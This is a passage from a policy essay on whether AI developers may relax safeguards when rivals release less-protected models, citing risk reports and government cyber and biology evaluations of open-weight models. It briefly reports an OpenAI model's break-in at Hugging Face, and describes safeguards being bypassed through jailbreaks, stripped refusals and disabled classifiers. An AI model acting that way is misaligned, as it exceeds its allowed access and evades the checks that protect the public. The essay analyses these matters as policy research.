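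| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead lasts only as long as its lead, and delaying would shrink that lead. If the company were six months ahead of its nearest rival, it might gain about six months to improve its safeguards. It could then continue even if it still lacked a strong argument that the model was safe.

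The appendix does not cover cases where Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one rival is weak on safety. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all close to a highly capable model, and only one of the competitors has good safeguards. Anthropic has no lead that could require it to delay. It also doesn't have to match the careful competitor's overall level of safety, because that commitment applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. It might have to try to copy one of the careful competitor's less burdensome safeguards, but it could keep developing and releasing models in the meantime.

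This is deliberate, since the company rewrote the policy with this situation in mind. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. In April, after readers raised the point, it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But a company is always free to pause, so the clarification doesn't commit it to anything.

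Uncertainty about rivals also has a different effect here than in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it may relax its safeguards, so its requirements stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic is bound to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it may go ahead if they keep their work secret. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of the situations in its policy applies and will have to use its judgement. The policy does give careful competitors a reason to prove that they are careful, because this would commit Anthropic to match them.

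Anthropic can also alter these commitments by redefining the threshold they depend on. In July 2026, it specified that the threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Its reason, which seems sensible, was that the threshold was meant to mark the start of rapid self-improvement. But the same threshold determines when external review becomes mandatory and when Anthropic may have to delay for safety, so both duties could now begin later.

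### What the published Risk Reports say

Neither of the two Risk Reports published so far appears to have relied on marginal risk to justify going ahead. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models, and the risk that they would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, as "very low but not negligible". It said these ratings held for both marginal and absolute risk. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons as low but substantially uncertain.

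Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test because the risks were low and because remaining a leading developer let it do useful things, such as advising governments and making safety techniques cheap enough for others to adopt. It added that its argument might have to rely more on these benefits if the risks rose. It wrote its rules on marginal risk for roughly that situation.

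The report also includes a serious reservation about the company's argument, which is that Anthropic may help other developers, who might lack adequate safeguards, build powerful models faster. They can train on its models' answers, infer its methods, or attract more investment once it has shown that such models are profitable. A marginal-risk comparison treats rivals' models as given, but if Anthropic's earlier releases helped create them, Anthropic is partly responsible for some of the "existing" risk.

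Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI development makes the world more or less safe. Faster progress leaves less time for research, testing safeguards and regulation. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and it might mean that advanced AI arrives before computing power is plentiful enough to make progress even faster. This uncertainty matters for the 2026 rewrite because the argument that a careful company should keep developing AI depends on its presence doing more good than its contribution to the race does harm.

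In August, a second *Risk Report* (2026) raised the risk rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from very low to low, and no rating went above low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). thezvi's blog review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company again covered both absolute and marginal risk. Ratings of "low" would not normally trigger the disclosures about competitors, which apply only when industry-wide risk is high.

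By then, however, Anthropic had a system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release externally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities. If that continues, Anthropic may eventually be unable to argue that the risk is low, and would then have to stop or rely on another argument, such as marginal risk.

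The August report also revealed a mistake in the February one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, then revised its February verdict for the worse. One could see this as disclosure working, since Anthropic published an embarrassing error that outsiders would probably not have found, but it had also given a reassuring rating without knowing that one of its main safeguards was partly switched off. Comparisons with competitors would be even harder to get right, because Anthropic knows much less about their safeguards than about its own.

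The research organisation METR has examined the sections on automated research in both reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and criticised the argument's rigour. Anthropic had shared non-public material for that review, though its policy did not yet require such a review.

METR was more positive about the second report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reasonable people can evidently disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is awkward for the policy, because Anthropic's own conclusion on that question determines whether it must get an external review.

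### Reactions to the rewrite

GovAI gave the new policy qualified support, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

This is a good argument if Anthropic would have broken its old commitments, since people outside the company might have relied on a pause that was never going to happen. It is less persuasive if the commitments would have made Anthropic more cautious. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, because it needed them before it could release certain models. It hopes that public goals will put similar pressure on its staff, but missing a goal has milder consequences than missing a requirement, because the company can still release the model.

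The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expected the new documents to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but saw flexibility as their basic design principle. Anthropic says that it always intended the policy to be "a living document" and that it has openly acknowledged the change. That answers the charge of concealment better than the complaint about reliance, since someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to pause could not have known which parts of the promise would last.

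Anthropic has since slowed down without having specifically promised to. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), its current release pause will last six weeks, and the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented this and other recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The pause is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a competitive disadvantage for safety even when its rivals haven't committed to do the same. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if a less careful rival were about to overtake it, because six weeks is short and Anthropic chose the length itself.

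Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping development altogether. He considers it infeasible, and also undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also hopes that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, since they compete for the same recruits and customers, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

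Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, and would limit the pace of development. This fits Anthropic's diagnosis of a collective action problem, which no company can solve by changing its own policy. If a law held every serious competitor, including those abroad, to the same requirements, Anthropic would lose its main reason for not committing to them.

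## The case against relaxing because a rival has

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a rival's behaviour affect how careful they have to be. Their critics think a company's safety requirements should depend on the harm its own model could do, whatever other companies release. In the earlier laboratory example, these critics would always compare the company's model with the tools of 2021, so the company would still need its safeguard after the rival's release.

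Some people argue on moral grounds that a company should not relax its safety requirements because a rival has. Others point to how older industries treat safety, or think that some dangers need a limit that stays the same whatever competitors do.

### Whether a rival's recklessness is an excuse

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, makes the moral argument in a blog post, *Marginal risk is BS* (2026). He imagines a laboratory doing dangerous virus research with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Its staff then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable.

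Most people would agree with Krueger, but his example is easier than the case AI companies have in mind. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, the monthly chance of a pandemic is about 2%, and the first laboratory can cut it to 1% by fixing its own security. Its marginal risk is therefore almost as large as its absolute risk. A company that applied OpenAI's clause honestly would reach the same conclusion as Krueger, because the clause forbids a change that meaningfully increases the overall risk.

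An open-weight release is more like a laboratory that posts samples of a dangerous virus to anyone who asks. Suppose a second laboratory keeps the same virus locked up. Its locks now prevent much less, but many people would still want it to keep them, perhaps because a thief might not have heard of the first laboratory, or because the police might close it next week. Those are reasons to think that the locks still do some good. If everyone could get the virus permanently, it would be harder to say whom the locks protected. (Few people would want armed guards for samples of a common cold virus.)

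The law sometimes holds a company responsible for harm that its own precautions would not have prevented. Williams and colleagues describe someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable, which seems right because otherwise nobody would answer for an illness they caused together. An AI company that recognised a risk, protected against it, and then weakened the protection because of a competitor might be in an especially weak position, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

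This is a better analogy than the two careless laboratories, because the harm would have happened anyway. But a court decides who should pay after the harm, while a company has to decide beforehand which precautions are worth their cost. A mine owner could accept liability and still wonder whether the money for precautions would save more lives elsewhere.

Krueger concedes that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair defence, though he doubts many people would accept it from someone who puts everyone's lives at risk. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out when the defence is fair. He asked whether supporting AI companies breaks a deontological bar, which is a moral rule that people should follow even when breaking it seems to do more good.

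He first considers the rule that people should act as they would want everyone to act. But this would require Ukraine to abolish its army, since the world would be better off if every country did so. He settles on a weaker rule, that people should not do things that would be bad if everyone did them, unless others have broken the norm in a way that lets an enemy exploit those who keep it. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army, but a blogger may not spread misinformation just because other bloggers do, since an honest blogger can still succeed.

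On this test, a company could rarely justify dropping a safeguard because a rival lacks it. Keeping the safeguard might mean losing some customers and paying for extra computing power, but Alexander doesn't think losing 10% of potential subscriptions to less honest competitors justifies a blogger in joining them. Stopping development altogether while a reckless rival continues is closer to disarming. His test therefore supports Anthropic's refusal to promise a pause more than it supports a clause that lets a company weaken its biology filters.

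Alexander admits he can't say how large a loss would be enough. He also notices that his reasoning about broken norms would seem to excuse someone who becomes a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others. This makes it hard to trust the test in extreme cases, which matter most here.

His explanation of why people need such rules may be more useful. A particular assassination might improve the world, but far more people believe they can foresee this than can, so it is better if nobody tries. A company considering relaxing a safeguard is in a similar position, and it also has money at stake. A flat rule against relaxing safeguards would prevent a few harmless relaxations along with the harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often companies would misjudge the risk, which is an empirical question.

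### Comparisons with other industries

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison works well for harm that a company's own product causes directly. An airline's maintenance protects its own passengers just as much after a rival's planes crash. The same is true of an AI company's controls against its own model breaking out of a test environment.

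The comparison works less well for misuse, where passenger screening would be a closer parallel. If one airport stopped searching bags, hijackers could go there, and searches at the other airports would prevent fewer hijackings. The other airports would presumably keep searching, while governments pressed the careless one to resume or refused flights from it. No authority has comparable power over every AI developer. An airline can afford strict standards partly because its competitors have to meet them too, so the aviation comparison is also an argument for regulation.

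Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The name is a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good". This standard can only stay level or rise, because the comparison is with good existing systems. Under a marginal-risk clause, a company instead compares its model with a poorly protected one. Anthropic's commitment to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, where it can do so at similar cost, is closer to GAMAB.

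Research on viruses provides a partial exception. Williams and colleagues limit it to viruses that several laboratories already work with, because a novel pathogen would bring new risks that people are more likely to find unacceptable. Even then, the exception is a reason to let another laboratory start work, but it doesn't justify weaker containment. The equivalent for AI would be to let a company release a model whose dangerous abilities are already common, while still requiring full safeguards.

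### Limits that do not move with the market

Someone might accept marginal comparisons as useful for ordinary risks and still think some outcomes are too terrible for a company to bargain over. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposed thresholds for eight areas, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human oversight.

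They write that intolerable risks "are absolute", and that no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. Below that level, they accept that regulators and companies should weigh risks against benefits. They also think comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, provided it isn't the only comparison. Poorly protected models are already widespread, so almost any new model would look acceptable beside the worst of them. In their view, the fact that others leave risks unmitigated cannot excuse a company for doing the same.

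*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise warns that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. Its claim that most safety frameworks make such comparisons is probably too broad. The criticism fits Meta's wording better than OpenAI's biology threshold, which uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

The word "absolute" is slightly misleading, because Raman and colleagues still measure danger against a baseline. A model crosses their weapons threshold if it is substantially more useful for malicious purposes than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. A rival's release doesn't affect this marginal comparison, because the baseline is pre-AI.

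Their cyber threshold is less rigid. It depends partly on whether attackers' methods are outpacing defences, and they suggest a more adaptive approach to cyber risk because people can patch software more easily than they can build physical defences against biological weapons. A rival's release might therefore justify a change indirectly. If it led defenders to repair the flaws that both companies' models can find, the second model would be less dangerous, and the company could cite those repairs as its reason for the change.

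Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, setting thresholds well below the level at which harm becomes severe, because tests miss some abilities and people can get around most safeguards. A company that relaxes a requirement because of a rival gives up part of this margin, even though its tests are no more reliable than before.

A fixed limit can apply either to the total risk in the world or to one company's contribution. Suppose that, in the laboratory example, a company sets a limit of 20 successes a year in total. Its rival's model has already raised the number to 50, and the company cannot bring it back down by changing its own model. If the limit is instead that the company's model may add at most ten successes a year to what people would achieve with the tools of 2021 alone, the company can meet it by keeping its safeguard.

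A single company can therefore promise to limit its own contribution, but only someone with authority over all the developers can enforce a limit on the total. Raman and colleagues want governments to help set the thresholds, and cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should do so. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses a threshold. Technical feasibility doesn't show that a company would halt, particularly if its rivals had not.

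### Reactions to OpenAI's clause in 2025

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for Fortune the day after OpenAI introduced its marginal-risk clause. They quoted OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but didn't mention the conditions in the next sentence of OpenAI's announcement.

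Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused AI companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable systems despite admitting the risks. In that statement, he was talking about the race in general and didn't discuss the wording of the clause.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, addressed the clause more directly. He thought it foreshadowed a race to the bottom and was a sign that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone". He said competitive pressure, not safety, governed its decisions. He was right that OpenAI can change its commitments, but his claim about its motives now looks too strong. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold,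 while it improved its safeguards. A company that cared only about competition would probably not have done this, although OpenAI was responding to its own model's break-in at Hugging Face rather than to a careless rival.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed OpenAI's openness but worried about "moving the goalposts". She thought it would be troubling if companies gave less priority to particular risks just as their systems came closer to posing them. Her concern applies more clearly to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion than to the clause on rivals. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was objecting to a different change, to tests of fine-tuned models.

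Zach Stein-Perlman, a sceptic who reviews AI companies' safety practices, called the clause "good" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He didn't trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but he thought a promise to announce any change and share evidence was better than no promise. He also suggested that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. He supported the clause partly because he thought the framework was too weak to constrain OpenAI anyway.

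Marcus and Stein-Perlman both doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises when they became inconvenient. Marcus therefore found the exception alarming, while Stein-Perlman thought a company likely to lower its standards anyway should at least have to say so. An outsider's view of the exception therefore depends a lot on what they think OpenAI would do without it.

### What a fixed rule might cost

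Even if companies kept a fixed rule perfectly, it might do more harm than good. Suppose that keeping the safeguard in the laboratory example prevents two successes a year, but drives away so many customers that the company has to close a research team whose work would have prevented five. The rule would then have made the world more dangerous. The company might also lose influence over regulation and what other developers regard as normal practice.

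A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* raised a version of this objection, writing that people who build advanced AI do so because they think their participation improves the odds of a good future, not because they think it adds little risk. Krueger replied that he was criticising the acceptance of marginal risk as a general concept rather than particular people's reasons for their work. The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it says that a careful developer shouldn't stop while others continue, and the argument could succeed even if the company's models added some risk.

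A defender of fixed limits can accept their drawbacks on principle. On this view, a company must not help someone build a biological weapon, even if that person could get the help elsewhere and refusing would mean losing valuable research. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it should admit that the rule could sometimes lead to more deaths.

Those who defend fixed limits by their results have more to prove. They need to show that the safeguard still prevents enough harm to be worthwhile, or that the fixed rule itself does, perhaps by stopping companies from misjudging their own case. The rule might also help developers trust each other. In a later comment, Krueger suggested that if a single project were dangerous enough, developers would face something like a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. A firm promise would then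 be valuable because it would reassure rivals that they could safely be careful. It would be much less valuable if some rivals wanted to go ahead whatever anyone else did.

Defenders also need to show that a company can absorb the expense and delay. OpenAI's experience is mildly encouraging. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures, yet it was ready to release Astra a few weeks later. Williams and colleagues add that high standards can have commercial advantages, since a company known for safety may attract customers and staff and be better prepared for regulation, but they don't estimate how much these advantages are worth. Both points support keeping a particular safeguard more than they support stopping for a year while competitors carry on.

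The companies also bear a burden of proof. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, objected that Anthropic had never made a principled case that its work reduces risk on balance. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster if anyone builds it with present knowledge. They wanted Anthropic to quantify the risk it causes and the risk it prevents, and noted that NASA often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

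Anthropic has since published a cost-benefit argument in its Risk Reports, but the company describes the main risks in words such as "very low" and gives no comparable figure for the harm its research prevents. A company that wants to lower a safeguard on the grounds that its continued success makes the world safer should be able to estimate how much harm the change would cause and how much its research would prevent. Those estimates would be very uncertain, but outsiders could challenge them.

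## Whether a company can verify that a rival's release has changed the risk

A company that lowers a safeguard because of a rival has to be right about the rival. It would need to establish four things:

- the rival's model is capable enough to cross the same threshold as the company's own
- the rival's safeguards prevent less misuse in practice
- people who want to cause harm can get the rival's model, and do
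- the situation will last.

A company could be right about what a rival's model can do and wrong about who can use it. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company that relaxed its cyber safeguards that month because of GLM-5.3 would have been responding to a model that most criminals couldn't use. By October, its weights were public, and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked it as the best open-weight model on a cyber index run by the research group Epoch AI.

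### How a company could misjudge a rival

Williams and colleagues point out that a company must first decide whether the rival's model has crossed a threshold, and then whether the rival's safeguards are equivalent to its own. The company can ask how relaxing its own requirements would affect the total risk only after it has answered both questions.

A company might overrate a rival's model when deciding whether it has reached the threshold. Companies have difficulty assessing even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them, and explained that such judgements take longer as models approach a threshold. To assess a rival's model, the company may have to rely on the rival's papers and press releases, which can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on different tests.

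Anthropic's decision was sensible because uncertainty about its own model led it to add protection. If a company applied the same rule to a rival's model, treating it as dangerous whenever it couldn't rule this out, uncertainty would become a reason to remove protection. A company that wants to remove a safeguard should therefore have to show that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, not just that it might have.

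A company comparing its safeguards with a rival's might underrate the rival's. Developers keep some protections confidential, and a user can't always detect them from the model's behaviour. Two companies may also get equally good results with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

Both mistakes make relaxing a safeguard look more justified than it is. The opposite mistakes only lead a company to keep a safeguard it could have dropped, which costs money and frustrates some users. A company under competitive pressure may be inclined to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

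The risk of wrongly lowering a safeguard grows with the number of rivals a company assesses. Suppose it examines ten rival models, none of which would justify a relaxation, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise about each. If the errors are independent, it has about a 65% chance of making at least one such mistake, and one is enough for it to lower a safeguard.

Some evidence suggests that companies' published claims overrate their models. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, it placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of rewriting software tools in a different programming language. Scores on private tests are harder to inflate because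 developers can't train their models on the questions.

The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests more broadly, and suggests that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

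A company that runs its own tests on a rival's model might well underrate it, because its staff have had less practice getting good results from that model. The danger of overrating a rival's model therefore comes mainly from relying on published scores, and a company can reduce that danger by running its own tests.

### Government tests of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the easiest to test, because testers can privately run a copy that the developer can't change, and can remove its refusals. Two government bodies, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have done this kind of testing on several Chinese models.

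CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much the result depends on the ability in question. The table gives some of its scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported problems in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
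| Rewriting tools in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on the science questions, but scored little more than half as much on ExploitBench, which tests skills much closer to what a criminal would want. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixes it, and earns more points for building a more powerful attack. A company that used the science scores to argue that GLM-5.2 was as dangerous as its own model would have greatly overstated GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

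A company has to compare its model with the rival's on a quite specific ability. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures for two cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) but far lower on ExploitBench (54.4% to 78.0%). A company that compared the models on cybersecurity in general could cite whichever result suited it.

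CAISI measured safeguards separately from ability. For the ability tests, it used versions of the American models without their outer safeguards, such as classifiers. For the safeguard tests, it switched these back on to match what the public could use. GLM-5.2 had no outer safeguards in either set of tests, as would be true for someone running it on their own computers.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

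The nonprofit SaferAI got a more alarming result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two evaluations probably don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks. But a company that wanted to make GLM-5.2 look unprotected could cite SaferAI's result and leave out the malicious requests that the model refused in CAISI's tests.

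People can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so whether it refuses harmful requests matters less. CAISI tested only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts, and it describes the results as a lower bound.

AISI has concentrated on hacking. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which it gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from some a technically minded beginner could do to others that require a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. Another Chinese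 model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again.

The two institutes then jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model through its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, so a competitor could have had independent evidence about the model before publication of the weights made its release irreversible.

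Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts after the testers gave it initial access to the network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it never achieved a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they like, in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 of them. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. With these results, an American company could have shown in July that Kimi K3 was somewhat dangerous, but not that it was nearly as dangerous as the best American models.

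### What these tests leave out

None of these tests measured how much harm the models would cause. AISI's simulated networks in July had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. This is worrying for small businesses, but it falls well short of showing that the model could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

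Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a more realistic test, which used security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code for these fixes before users receive the updates, so attackers have a short time to work out what the flaw was. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that an open-weight model can attack widely used software, though it doesn't show that any criminal has done it.

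The evidence on biology is much weaker. CAISI's biology test recorded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions could look very dangerous. To show that a rival's model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biology, a company would need evidence that the model helps people with basic training make a weapon. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't provide this, and AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. The same rival model might therefore give a company good evidence for relaxing a cyber safeguard but almost none for relaxing a biology one.

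### How far open models trail, and why the date matters

Several groups estimate how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. They do this by finding the earliest closed model that performed equally well.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months behind |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months behind |
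| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days behind |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days behind |

The last two estimates come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that combines many benchmarks. By this measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in hacking was about twice as long, though it concerned a different model. A company that relied on the general figure could conclude that an open-weight model matched its own in hacking when it was months behind.

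Even for one model, the measured gap changes with the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The gap grew because it is counted from the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, whose score Kimi K3.1 Pro matched. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap larger.

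An open-weight model that is three to seven months behind a company's newest model is roughly as capable as a model the company released three to seven months ago, so at best it gives the company a reason to reconsider the safeguards on that older model. In early December the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, so Kimi's release would be weak evidence about whether Fable 5.2 needs its safeguards.

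A threshold can hide this difference, because two models can both be above OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity even if one is much better at hacking than the other. A company that checks only whether the rival's model has crossed the threshold might then relax the safeguards on a model that can do things the rival's can't. To avoid this, the company would have to compare the two models on the tasks that make its own model dangerous.

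Findings also go out of date quickly, and newer ones sometimes support the company's case. In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that had produced no full exploits in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a tightly restricted Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held at 4 to 7 months, but the hacking ability of models that anyone can download had risen considerably.

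Moonshot said when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Yet the model did not refuse any of AISI's cyber tasks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, adds that AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Moonshot's claim may still be true, since the model might have been better at hacking without the changes. But a competitor could not have learned from the announcement how much danger remained, and would have had to test the model or wait for AISI to do so.

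### Closed rivals

A company has much weaker evidence about a rival's closed model. It can use the rival's public service, but it can't remove the model's refusals or see what other safeguards are in place. If the model fails at a dangerous task, the company may not know whether the model lacks the ability or has it but didn't show it.

A successful test is more informative than a failed one. If testers repeatedly get a closed model to complete a dangerous task through its public service, they have shown that the model can do the task and that its safeguards failed to stop them at the time. But they haven't shown that a criminal could do the same. The rival might monitor conversations and ban accounts hours or days later, which a tester who stopped after one success would not discover. It might also give well-known security researchers more freedom than ordinary customers.

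Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months that its biology classifiers were off for some contractors, so a company could easily be wrong about which of a rival's safeguards are working.

The best evidence about a closed model would come from the rival itself. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and each relaxed some outer safeguards for the tests. Williams and colleagues cite this exercise as the kind of collaboration that could help a company assess a competitor. But the tests mostly examined the models' behavior, such as whether they would deceive users or go along with harmful requests. The tests weren't designed to show whether one company's model had crossed the other's capability thresholds.

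Rivals also have little reason to help a competitor prove them careless. If OpenAI showed Anthropic a serious weakness in Claude's safeguards, Anthropic would presumably fix it, and OpenAI would lose its justification for relaxing its own requirements, which would be good for safety. A claim about a closed rival is therefore most convincing when the company has told the rival about the problem and the rival has refused to act.

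### Whether dangerous people use the model, and for how long

A company can determine what a rival's open-weight model can do but will struggle to find out who is using it. If the model is closed, its developer can see who is misusing it but may not tell competitors.

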